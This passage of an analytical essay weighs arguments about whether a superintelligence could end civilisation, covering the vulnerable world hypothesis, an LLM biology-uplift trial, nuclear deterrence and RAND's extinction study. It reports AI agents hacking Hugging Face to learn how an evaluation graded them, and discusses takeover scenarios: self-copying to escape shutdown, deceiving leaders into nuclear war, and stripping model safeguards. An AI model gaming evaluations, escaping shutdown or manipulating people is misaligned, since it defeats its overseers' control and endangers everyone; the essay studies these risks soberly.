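The same problem affects his claim that most of the risk comes from whichever weapon the most people can use. He counts only two individuals who could trigger a global nuclear catastrophe, against many thousands who might manage a biological one. But if those two also had a one-in-a-million chance each per year, his formula would give a median of nearly 350,000 years before nuclear war ended civilisation, which few people who have studied the Cold War would believe. Each of the two would need only about a 1-in-670 chance per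 year to match the combined risk from all 3,000 biologists. National leaders have rivals, crises and reasons to strike first that most biologists don't. A hostile superintelligence, as its believers describe it, would also be a single actor with unusually strong reasons to attack.

### Would 50,000 dangerous people come first?

Sotos argues that adding a machine with the goal of killing everyone to the world is equivalent to giving 50,000 more people the ability to end civilisation. He thinks the spread of that ability to 50,000 more people is more likely than the rise of such a machine, and will happen sooner. As a rough guide to how many people might already know how to create such a plague, he counts about 180,000 who published at least five scientific articles on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If all of them could create one, each with the usual one-in-a-million chance, civilisation's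 median lifetime would be 3.8 years.

The table shows how his hostile superintelligence, at 5 percent a year, would affect worlds with different numbers of dangerous people. The other assumptions are his.

| People able to end civilisation | Median lifetime without the superintelligence | Median lifetime with it |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 231 years | 13 years |
| 50,000 | 14 years | 7 years |
| 180,000 | just under 4 years | 3 years |

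His answer works in the last row, where people are so dangerous that the machine can't shorten the remaining time by much. In the middle row, the 50,000 people arrive before the machine, as he expects, but the machine still halves the remaining time.

The last row is hard to believe. Someone who has written five papers involving genetic techniques could not necessarily design, make and successfully release a plague, and Sotos admits that these numbers are speculative. Civilisation's survival is also slight evidence against them, because if 180,000 people had been this dangerous since 2015, it would have had only about a one-in-seven chance of lasting until now. It may have been lucky, but a simpler explanation is that far fewer people have the ability or that those who have it are much less inclined to use it.

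He also points out that risk cannot exceed 100 percent. If biologists already had a 99 percent chance of ending civilisation within 20 years, a superintelligence could add at most one percentage point. But in his main example the biologists have only about a 6 percent chance of doing so in that time, so a superintelligence could add much more. And if governments took his advice and made biotechnology much safer, superintelligence would make up a larger share of the remaining danger. His argument is a reason to deal with plagues first, as long as they are the more urgent threat, but not to ignore superintelligence for good.

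### Independent actors and existing weapons

In the formula, the superintelligence is one more actor that neither helps nor hinders the others. But a machine that could persuade people might recruit some of the biologists, and one that gave out dangerous knowledge would increase the number of actors. It could also run as many copies and so count as more than one actor, though copies pursuing a single plan would hardly be independent of one another.

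Sotos's estimate of the median lifetime could also be too low, because a superintelligence that needed people, or merely wanted its laboratories left undisturbed, might stop anyone from releasing a plague. Sotos considers building a benevolent superintelligence to protect humanity and rejects the idea as the height of hubris. He may be right that nobody should count on it, but his calculation is still incomplete without that possibility.

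He also assumes that a new superintelligence would begin with the weapons that already exist. It might invent others, but would not need to if people had left the existing ones unguarded. In a chart that matches threats to the kinds of mind that could produce them, he lists "new inventions" as the only threat that requires a superintelligence. He expects people to be able to make even killer robots and self-replicating nanomachines without a superintelligence's help.

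Bostrom and Yudkowsky would reply that "new inventions" is the entry that worries them, because a hostile machine might have good reason to invent something else if the existing weapons left survivors.

Sotos's practical reply is that a brilliant plan may need physical things that nobody has made yet, such as billions of doses of a virus. People could interfere while the machine was acquiring them, though it is unclear how long they would have. He adds that snakes, with their tiny brains, kill about 100,000 people a year. These deaths show that intelligence does not make anyone invulnerable, but they do not threaten human survival.

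### The vulnerable world

Another version of the view places the danger in what people might learn to make. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

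Nuclear weapons could have been what Nick Bostrom calls a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. When the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, nobody knew how hard it would be to make a bomb. A bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagines a world in which a battery, some metal and some glass were enough. Szilard could try to keep the method secret, but other physicists would eventually discover it. Governments could close physics departments and confiscate glass, but probably only after several cities had been destroyed. Eventually so many people would build bombs, out of hatred, for extortion or to see what happened, that civilisation might not survive.

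Nick Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing forbidden acts, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and people have a wide range of motives. They include a few people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", who would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them.

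He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world economic output for over a decade. This threshold is much lower than the one for an existential risk. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

The apocalyptic residual resembles the dangerous biologists in Sotos's formula, but the two writers seem to disagree about how much reducing the number of such people would help. In the formula, halving the number of dangerous people doubles the median lifetime. Bostrom guesses that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk from such technologies by only 5 or 10 percent.

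His reason is that nobody knows how many destructive people it would take to devastate civilisation with a new technology. It might take one, if each could kill billions, or many thousands, if each could kill far fewer. Suppose the number is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 100,000. Halving the number of destructive people then prevents disaster only if the number needed lies between the new total and the old one, and the chance of that is about 6 percent.

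The formula supports his view when there are very many dangerous people. With 180,000 of them, the median lifetime of civilisation is just under 4 years, and with 90,000 it is just under 8, but civilisation would almost certainly end within a century either way. Halving the number is much more useful when there are 3,000, because it cuts the chance that civilisation ends within a century from about 26 percent to 14. Keeping dangerous knowledge from spreading is therefore most useful while few people have it.

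### Recipes for ruin

The physicist Michael Nielsen had developed similar ideas, largely before he read Bostrom's paper. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023), he defines "recipes for ruin" as simple instructions for something that would be almost impossible to govern and could end humanity or at least do catastrophic damage. Nobody knows of such a recipe. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (Nielsen, 2023), he sets AI aside and asks whether an all-knowing oracle could tell a bright teenager with $10,000 and a month to spare how to destroy the world.

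Arrangements of matter arise in nature more or less at random, and only a minute fraction of the possible ones have ever occurred. A scientist who understands the subject can search for the others deliberately. It therefore doesn't follow, as many people assume, that if matter could be arranged so dangerously, it would already have happened by accident.

Nielsen also describes a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide, which normally puts fires out, and sand made of magnesium grains with a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants might never have seen a fire. A strong spark and a little oxygen could set the sand alight, and because burning magnesium can take oxygen from carbon dioxide, the fire might spread across the planet. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations, but if the chemistry works, the inhabitants are safe only as long as they do not understand it, and they have no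 way of knowing that.

This shows that a civilisation could be in such danger without suspecting it, though it is no evidence that ours is. Nielsen uses the name "Friendly World Hypothesis" for the opposite possibility, that technology is extremely unlikely ever to make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable. He suspects that most people assume it without having considered the alternative.

Superintelligence matters here because it might find a recipe that people would otherwise take centuries to discover, or never discover at all. But Nielsen points out that some problems may be too hard even for a superintelligence, and that many discoveries need equipment or experiments. Nobody could work out from the laws of physics alone that human beings contain DNA, because that depends on the accidents of evolution. He expects reasoning alone to get furthest where people already have very accurate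 theories. If he is right, developing a new plague would probably require a lot of laboratory work, while finding some unsuspected possibility in physics or chemistry might require less.

### Why an obedient superintelligence might not help

Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the basic danger is the power a superintelligence would give to whoever used it. Even a machine that faithfully did what its users asked could help one of them end the world. He accepts that a superintelligence might also escape control, and treats this as one way a vulnerable world could meet disaster.

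Research that produces useful knowledge tends to produce dangerous knowledge too. Quantum mechanics led to modern materials, electronics and much of molecular biology, and also helped lead to nuclear weapons. Developers can train a system to refuse dangerous requests, but Nielsen thinks such safeguards are unstable because other people can remove them or build systems without them. He cites a 2023 finding by the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues that, for a few hundred dollars, they could make a publicly available model much more likely to help with pandemic agents. Armies, criminals and people who object to censorship may want fewer restrictions than a company would choose.

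According to Nielsen, someone worried about recipes for ruin can therefore only hope that no such recipes exist, that a superintelligence could not find them, that its safeguards would always prevent people from getting them, or that nobody who got one would be both willing and able to use it. He strongly doubts all four.

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese cult whose leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse they had predicted. By the mid-1990s it had more than 10,000 members, some of them trained scientists. One historian writes that police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill more than four million people, but the cult's attacks killed dozens. A few people who wanted to end the world have therefore had money and scientific training and still failed. Nielsen fears that a superintelligence would supply the competence they lacked.

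Nielsen argues that alignment research speeds up the arrival of dangerous capabilities, because making AI systems reliable also makes them easier to sell and more attractive to investors. In notes from 2023, he compared this research to work on the mechanisms that control when a nuclear bomb goes off, since nobody would build bombs that exploded at random. In the same notes, he said he was torn about whether people should do alignment research, because it might also be the only way to learn how to build safe systems.

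He probably goes too far in saying that control is not the fundamental issue. One of his four hopes is that safeguards will hold, which is unlikely if developers cannot control their systems at all. A machine pursuing its own goals would also be a different sort of user from a suicidal cult, because it might have ordinary instrumental reasons to do what very few people would ever want to do. But he is right that solving the control problem would leave the danger from the weapons in place, so even an obedient superintelligence could still be dangerous.

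An obedient superintelligence could also help defenders. For example, people could restrict laboratory equipment and check orders for synthetic DNA, and they might use AI to do both better. Nielsen calls this the best reply to his argument, and he agrees that dealing with problems as they appear has usually worked. But he worries that capabilities might improve too quickly for institutions to keep up.

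Bostrom thinks that stabilising a vulnerable world in general would require extremely effective policing and much stronger global governance. He imagines everybody wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI systems checking the recordings for suspicious activity. He says almost nothing in the paper about the drawbacks, which he considers well known, and does not claim that the benefits would outweigh them. Nielsen recoils from the tags but wonders whether some form of surveillance could detect catastrophic threats and still protect people's freedom. Neither has shown that such a system would work, and a government that controlled one could use it to make itself very hard to remove.

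### Does present AI make people more dangerous?

The most direct evidence on whether AI turns beginners into capable biologists comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted five tasks that together model the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers let 76 of them use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters meant to block dangerous biology turned off. Neither group received instructions or human help.

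The main test was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent), a difference that chance easily explains. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 69 percent succeeding compared with 55 percent of the other group, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have slightly hindered people, helped them considerably, or had an effect anywhere in between.

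AI may still have helped the participants who used it. The researchers had planned for about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to complete the central tasks. So few people in either group did that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result does make a very large effect on beginners unlikely, at least with these models and this amount of practice.

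Part of the difficulty was practical skill, which is hard to get from text. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. The models frequently gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a beginner often couldn't have noticed these errors. This is some evidence that knowledge is not the only barrier. But the 180,000 people in Sotos's count are published scientists who may already have the practical skills, and the trial did not test anyone like them.

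A real attempt would be harder in some respects, because Hong and colleagues provided a fully equipped laboratory and participants did not have to acquire the materials or combine the tasks into a single project. But a determined group could take longer than eight weeks and would by now have better models. The researchers warn against using their results to estimate the worst case.

No comparable trial with models from 2026 seems to be public, so the newer evidence comes mainly from developers testing their own products. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) states that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced malicious groups. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons.

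Anthropic's finding and the trial are compatible, because a well-funded group can hire people with the practical skills that the beginners lacked. There are few such groups, but a few may be enough, as the example of the single dangerous billionaire shows. The finding applies to the model with its safeguards removed, so the danger depends partly on whether Anthropic can keep them in place and whether other developers of equally capable models add their own.

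## The view that superintelligence would meet the same limits as other technologies

Sotos and Nielsen accept that a superintelligence could do terrible damage with the right weapons. Other writers doubt that even a superintelligence would be able to do this. They argue that even a brilliant plan has to go through factories, laboratories, laws and other people to have any effect, and that these have slowed earlier technologies too.

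The best-known statement of this view is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, and that treating it as a separate species is a mistake. The word does not mean unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They call superintelligence, as people usually conceive of it, incoherent.

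### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2025), think the word "intelligence" has confused the debate because it covers both capability and power. A system is capable if it performs tasks well, and powerful if it can change the world around it. An engineer who goes to prison keeps her capability but loses most of her power. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to stay in control even when AI is far more advanced than today, and controlling AI to become a growing part of human work.

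The distinction is sound, and Sotos relied on something like it when he imagined Stalin in Switzerland. But capability is also one way to acquire power, so it matters how easily capability turns into power. A sceptic quoted in *Monday AI Radar 19* accuses people who predict doom of treating intelligence as the only bottleneck because they assume more of it would remove all the others. He writes that intelligence is "neither omniscience nor omnipotence". The blogger who quotes him replies that a misaligned superintelligence could not wipe out humanity instantly but would find a way in time.

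That reply is a large concession, because if the bottlenecks are real, people might have months or years to notice the danger and act on it. The blogger also assumes that a superintelligence would eventually overcome every obstacle, but whether it could depends on what the obstacles are.

### Why useful technologies spread slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor treat inventing new AI methods, developing products that use them, and adopting those products as separate processes. Methods can improve very fast while adoption takes decades. Factory owners got little benefit from electric motors for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because they first had to redesign their factories around production lines and change how they organised and trained their workers.

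Generative AI seems to have spread much faster, but people used it little at first. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults were using it, yet it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

Adoption of AI is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It based its predictions partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do after suspecting sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals, regulators and other cautious institutions to keep adopting AI slowly because of failures like this.

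They also argue that some knowledge is slow to acquire. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because they had to learn on real roads, where a mistake could kill someone. New knowledge about medicines or economic policy may require experiments on people, and societies will not let AI developers run these without limit.

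These examples are good evidence about how quickly AI will transform hospitals or the economy, but weaker evidence about a hostile machine, because many of the delays come from people waiting for permission or making sure that a product is safe. A system that had escaped its owners would not seek regulatory approval. Narayanan partly acknowledges this when he tells Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026), that the bottlenecks matter especially if someone wants to "derive something useful" from AI. The need for experiments is harder to avoid, since even a machine with no scruples would have to wait for the results.

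Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim to have shown what a superintelligence could or could not do. They describe a world with AI far more advanced than today's but no superintelligence, and of what comes after it they say, "We do not know." They see no need to look further ahead because they reject the idea of a sudden leap in capability. The philosopher David Thorstad also rejects it and argues against an intelligence explosion. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that AI could still differ from earlier technologies even if its effects arrive gradually at first. This is correct, although a gradual start would give people more chances to find out whether it does.

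### Permits, protesters and suppliers

In CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?* (2026), Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, applies the distinction between intelligence and power to Bostrom's paperclip machine. He argues that the machine would need planning permission to cover the planet in paperclip factories. If it somehow got permission, interest groups would go to court and environmental activists would block the bulldozers. Walsh suggests that data centres are the closest thing to paperclip factories today, and people are increasingly resisting them.

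This is a good objection to a machine that builds paperclip factories openly while people are still in charge. But Bostrom and Yudkowsky expect a superintelligence to anticipate the bulldozer blockade and either hide its work or wait until nobody can stop it. It could also work through companies that already have permits, and it might persuade the courts and protesters. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2026 preprint by Kobi Hackenburg and others in which AI systems proved more persuasive than expert humans. But a system can be more persuasive than experts and still not be able to persuade anyone of anything, and it may be much harder to talk people into giving up their land or their lives.

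Walsh's own article contains an example of how little friction there can be. In August 2026, researchers at Stanford announced that they had used an AI model to design 16 new viruses. They sent the genetic sequences to a mail-order laboratory, which sent back the viruses in test tubes. The experiment cost a couple of hundred thousand dollars at most. Walsh thinks that killing everyone with a virus would still be remarkably hard. But the experiment required no construction that activists could have blocked, and friction can only be relied on if it exists where the danger is.

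Building things on a large scale is harder. In his chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume from the research organisation RAND, the political scientist James Fearon considers a superintelligence that has worked out how to make swarms of drones fight extremely well. He points out that somebody would still have to build the factories, organise production and fit the drones into an army's operations. This involves thousands of small decisions, made by people who want different things and know things that the planner does not.

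Much of that delay might disappear if AI systems did the work instead of people. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, warns in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) that there could soon be billions of AI agents that are better than the best humans at almost everything and think much faster. Copies of one system might not have the conflicting interests that slow down an army or a ministry, and they could work on thousands of problems at once.

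They could not speed up everything, however. Suppose a drone factory takes four years, three for design, negotiation and paperwork and one for construction. A workforce that did the first three years' work 100 times faster would finish the project in just over a year. If it could also build 100 times faster, the project would take about two weeks. Better planning and more robots might shorten construction too, but processes such as concrete setting and cells growing would still take time.

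### Could a superintelligence cancel a nuclear deterrent?

Fearon mainly asks whether the first state to get advanced AI could use it to dominate the others. He deliberately includes superintelligence in the question and concludes that it would not let a state conquer a country with a well-protected nuclear arsenal.

North Korea has less than half the population of South Korea and a tiny economy compared with that of the United States or China. Before it had nuclear weapons, a determined great power could have overrun it unless another great power defended it. Now any invader risks losing some of its own cities. Fearon argues that neither enormous economic growth nor brilliant battlefield tactics would change this. An attacker would need to destroy all the defender's weapons before they could be used or stop them from reaching their targets.

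To destroy all of a country's nuclear weapons, the attacker would have to find and simultaneously hit several submarines, missile launchers that move by road, bombers in hiding or in the air, and weapons in deep underground stores. The sensors, missiles and software would all have to work in an operation that nobody could ever have tested. Fearon gives no figures, but as an illustration, if 1,000 independent steps each had a 99.9 percent chance of succeeding, the chance that they all succeeded would be about 37 percent. To raise this to 99 percent, each step could fail only about once in 100,000 attempts. A real attack could succeed despite some minor failures, but not if many failures left a warhead aimed at a city.

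The defender would also respond. It could build decoys, or choose where to send its forces by tossing a coin in private, so that no amount of intelligence could predict the choice. If AI made it possible to find submarines anywhere in the oceans, Russia could put its missile submarines in Lake Baikal and the United States could put its own in Lake Superior. To protect its communications from hackers, a state could disconnect more of its systems from outside networks and use codes printed on paper.

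Fearon argues that a perfect missile defence would be even harder to build. Some missiles can change course unpredictably, and a state that did not trust its missiles could smuggle small bombs into the enemy's cities in advance, perhaps along drug-smuggling routes. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it was worried about American missile defences.

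Some of these limits would bind a superintelligence much more tightly than others. It could not send a signal faster than light or predict a coin toss without the necessary information. But finding submarines is an engineering problem that better sensors and analysis could make easier. Fearon cites Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, who argues that combining data from so many sensors may be beyond any computer, especially when the defender uses decoys. If Geist is right, this limit would also apply to a superintelligence, but it would not rule out other ways of disabling the weapons.

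Fearon makes one large exception, for a superintelligence that could control the minds of a country's leaders or the people who operate its weapons. He is not sure what anybody could do in that case. He complains that useful discussion becomes impossible once people may credit AI with any ability that physics allows, because there would then be no defence and the only rational policy would be to destroy all such research immediately. He presents this as a reason to assume some limits on what AI could do, although some people who fear superintelligence do want a worldwide halt to the most advanced AI development.

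Rendall and colleagues suggest that people who speculate about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear deterrent may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Their warning that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable applies here too. But it gives no reason to think that the superintelligence would succeed, and Fearon has named specific obstacles that anyone trying to disarm a deterrent would have to overcome.

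The more serious problem is that his argument is about states, and he says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten global security on their own. Deterrence works by threatening something the attacker values, usually its cities, and a misaligned superintelligence might not value any city. If it ran in American data centres, the United States would have to bomb its own territory to retaliate. A superintelligence that depended on power stations and chip factories would have a reason to avoid nuclear war, but only while it needed them.

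A machine trying to kill people could persuade them to use their nuclear weapons, as in the scenario Russell described to AFP, and would then have no need to disable the weapons. It might need to deceive only a few leaders during a crisis, which requires much less than mind control. The submarines and decoys that make an arsenal hard to destroy would then make the war harder to stop. Researchers at RAND have studied the separate question of whether such a war could kill everyone.

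### Points at which people could intervene

Some sceptics accept that a superintelligence might be dangerous but expect people to have many chances to prevent a disaster. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, call this the "checkpoints for intervention" argument and reconstruct it from books, interviews and articles. On this view, a catastrophe could happen only if people first built the superintelligence, then let it control the resources it needs, automated the whole economy, gave it access to weapons of mass destruction and failed to switch it off when it became threatening. These sceptics conclude that people can prevent the catastrophe because they could intervene at each of these points.

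The psychologist Steven Pinker says that if a doomsday computer would be so dangerous, people should simply not build one. The AI researcher Blake Richards and his co-authors argue that even after it was built, a superintelligence would depend on people for electricity, chips and maintenance, much as people depend on plants for oxygen, so it would want to preserve humanity.

Swoboda and colleagues think the later checkpoints would offer little protection. Like Rendall and colleagues, they expect a superintelligence to copy itself before anyone could switch it off. They add that it could make money on financial markets, break into weapons systems, and become so entangled with power grids and banks that turning it off would cause chaos.

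This reply is persuasive that a superintelligence would not need people's permission, but less persuasive that it would not depend on them. Even a machine with a billion dollars would need people to make its chips until robots could do all the work. Richards and his co-authors therefore have a good argument that a superintelligence would not kill everyone early on. Their argument no longer works once the economy is fully automated, and companies have commercial reasons to automate it whether or not a machine encourages them.

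Swoboda and colleagues think the first checkpoint, before anyone builds a superintelligence, is more promising. For it to work, people would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous and agree not to build it. AI systems have acquired abilities their developers did not predict, and researchers still understand little about how the systems work inside. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that employs one of the review's authors, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, but no leading laboratory joined.

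The companies that refused faced strong competition and saw little immediate danger, so they might behave differently after a frightening incident. By September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was calling on the industry to "pace the frontier". But a checkpoint is useful only if the most reckless developer also stops at it, whether by choice or because someone forces it to.

### Does talk of extinction serve the AI companies?

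Some critics suspect that companies encourage talk of extinction because it makes their products look powerful and distracts from the harm they already do. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru has called such talk a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI, and an editorial in *Nature* argued in 2023 that it attracts investment and weakens calls for regulation.

Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for this. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products, and telling governments that its product might kill everyone would be a risky strategy for an AI company. Public interest in present harms such as bias has also held steady or grown alongside the worry about extinction. They accept that there may be some trade-offs,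 since measures that reduce bias might do nothing to prevent extinction.

By 2026 some people had nearly the opposite suspicion. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* reports that they attribute the calls for a slowdown to a desire to rein in AI companies' vast spending. Either motive is possible, but an accusation that fits both higher and lower spending is hard to test. It is also a poor fit for some of the people involved, such as Hinton, who left Google to criticise the industry freely. And a company could exaggerate a danger for money and still be right that the danger exists.

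### What the sceptics changed after the incidents of 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor want societies to become more resilient, so that they can better withstand catastrophes and recover from them. They argue that drastic measures to prevent superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology, with mainly familiar harms such as inequality. Rules modelled on nuclear arms control would also be hard to apply to AI. In the RAND volume, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that nuclear technology needs visible facilities with few other uses, whereas military and civilian AI are often functionally identical.

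Resilience is a sensible goal if people can learn from one disaster before the next. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* adds that an AI that could design a deadly virus could also help develop vaccines. That would be true of a superintelligence that did what people asked. But Swoboda and colleagues warn that humanity would probably get only one chance against a superintelligence that was working to prevent people from recovering.

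In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that keeping control of AI would require neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They revisited this in September 2026, in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, after hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Many cybersecurity specialists blamed OpenAI for neglecting basic precautions, while many AI safety researchers saw a failure of alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that known methods would have prevented the attack, but they now write that controlling AI agents is "not a solved problem" and that people will keep control of more capable agents only if they invest enough in it. They want new research, legal liability for AI companies and standards for how those companies run themselves, and describe themselves as "cautiously optimistic".

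This is a real change, because control now depends on work that companies and governments may not do. The attack also counts against another of their earlier claims, that AI's risks arise mainly during deployment rather than development, because the agents did their damage during a test. The two have changed their views less on the pace of progress. In the title of an August 2026 essay, listed in *At a glance*, they state that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research.

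Other sceptics' claims are mostly about the present. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, Newport writes that nobody has any idea how to create a superintelligence. If he is right, there is more time to prepare, but his claim is not evidence of what a superintelligence would do if somebody later built one. Breakthrough Journal sees little evidence that the agents in the Hugging Face attack acted of their own volition, though it accepts that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous.

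Christiano thinks the attack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles to overcome and did not aim to take over completely. Those are large exceptions. The agents also worked entirely through computer networks, where they needed no planning permission, factories or laboratory results. The attack is therefore strong evidence that rules and permissions may not hold back a capable system, but it did not test the physical limits that the sceptics' case against extinction mostly depends on.

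## Could nuclear weapons, pathogens or greenhouse gases kill everyone?

The sceptics' case depends mostly on physical limits, and in May 2025 Michael Vermeer and his RAND colleagues Lathrop and Moon tried to establish some of those limits. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* examines whether an AI system that set out to kill every human could do it with nuclear weapons, with pathogens or by heating the planet. They concluded that it would be extremely difficult, but nuclear weapons were the only one of the three for which they found no plausible way to do it.

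They counted only the death of the whole species, although Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some people who talk about AI and doom also include the collapse of civilisation.

### What RAND tested

Vermeer describes the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity", because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They then tried to disprove it by working out how an AI system might exploit each threat and what obstacles it would face.

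They asked only whether the system could succeed, leaving aside whether it would try. This let them avoid the argument about instrumental goals, so their findings are useful to people on either side of it. It also meant assuming the worst about the machine, as Sotos recommends.

One convincing scenario would refute the hypothesis, but failing to find one would not show that people are safe. Three researchers can only examine the scenarios they think of, and the three scenarios in this study all use means that people already have or can foresee. The study therefore can't rule out Bostrom and Yudkowsky's worry that a superintelligence would invent something new. It can help show whether the known means would leave survivors, which Sotos's formula couldn't.

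### Blast, heat and fallout

A nuclear explosion first does damage through heat and a shock wave. The heat can burn people and start fires kilometres away, according to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the United States Congress requested. The shock wave knocks down buildings and starts more fires in the rubble.

These effects are terrible but local. The climate scientist Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a war in which 4,400 weapons hit cities in the United States, Russia, China and several other countries would kill about 360 million people directly. If all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads killed people at the same rate, just under a billion of the more than eight billion people alive would die. Larger warheads would each kill more people, but attackers would run out of big cities and have to aim at smaller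 and smaller places.

Fallout reaches further than the explosion itself. An explosion near the ground throws up soil and pulverised buildings, which mix with radioactive material. The heavier particles come down within about a day, mostly downwind, while finer ones can travel round the world. By a common rule of thumb, the radiation from fresh fallout drops to a tenth of its strength each time its age increases sevenfold, so after two days it is about a hundredth as strong as it was an hour after the explosion. People who stay under cover for a couple of weeks avoid most of the dose, although some land may be unsafe to farm for much longer.

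The University of Exeter's *Nuclear war at Ukraine–Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption* describes simulations that suggest even a small war there could spread fallout across much of the world. But fallout can reach a place without killing everyone in it, and Vermeer says there are too few warheads to irradiate all the planet's usable farmland. The National Academies' review does not assess this claim, because its terms of reference excluded fallout.

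### Nuclear winter

Most of the deaths in a large nuclear war would probably come from hunger. Burning cities produce soot. Rain and settling remove most of it from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot that rises above the weather into the stratosphere can remain for years, partly because sunlight heats it and helps keep it there. The soot blocks sunlight, so the ground below becomes colder and drier, and crops fail even in countries that took no part in the war.

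Eos, an Earth science magazine, reports on simulations of a severe nuclear winter in which temperatures dropped to nearly 10°C below normal after two or three years. Sunlight at the surface fell by about 75 percent and rainfall by about 58 percent.

Xia and colleagues estimated how many people would starve. They used a climate model to estimate the weather that would follow six possible amounts of soot, from 5 million to 150 million tonnes. They fed the results into models of crops and fisheries, then compared the food left in each country with what its people would need, assuming that international trade in food would stop.

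In the smallest simulated war, India and Pakistan use 100 weapons, each as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The explosions kill about 27 million people, and 255 million have no food by the end of the second year. In the largest, with 4,400 weapons, more than 5 billion people have no food by the end of the second year, and the world's crops provide about 90 percent fewer calories after three or four years.

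The researchers used the 2010 population, which was 6.7 billion in the countries they covered. Subtracting the people killed directly and those without food leaves roughly a billion. Australia would do best, because wheat supplies much of its food and its wheat harvest held up well in the model. New Zealand would also suffer less than most countries, though both would probably have to cope with many refugees.

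The estimate of a billion survivors may be too high, because it assumes that each country would share out its food to keep as many people alive as possible. Few governments could manage that in a famine, let alone after a nuclear war. Continued trade, on the other hand, would help more people survive. Either way, the estimate would have to be wrong by an enormous factor for everyone to die.

### The dispute over soot

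Scientists disagree about whether a nuclear war would cause a nuclear winter. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, traces the disagreement to the 1980s, when the astronomer Carl Sagan warned that a nuclear attack could ruin the attacker's own climate. The physicist Edward Teller, of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, answered that too much was uncertain for anyone to know.

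Much the same groups still make up the two camps. Researchers at universities and civilian agencies generally expect severe cooling, while those at the American weapons laboratories expect much less. Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, one of these laboratories, predicted that fires would produce less soot than Xia's team assumed and spread it less widely.

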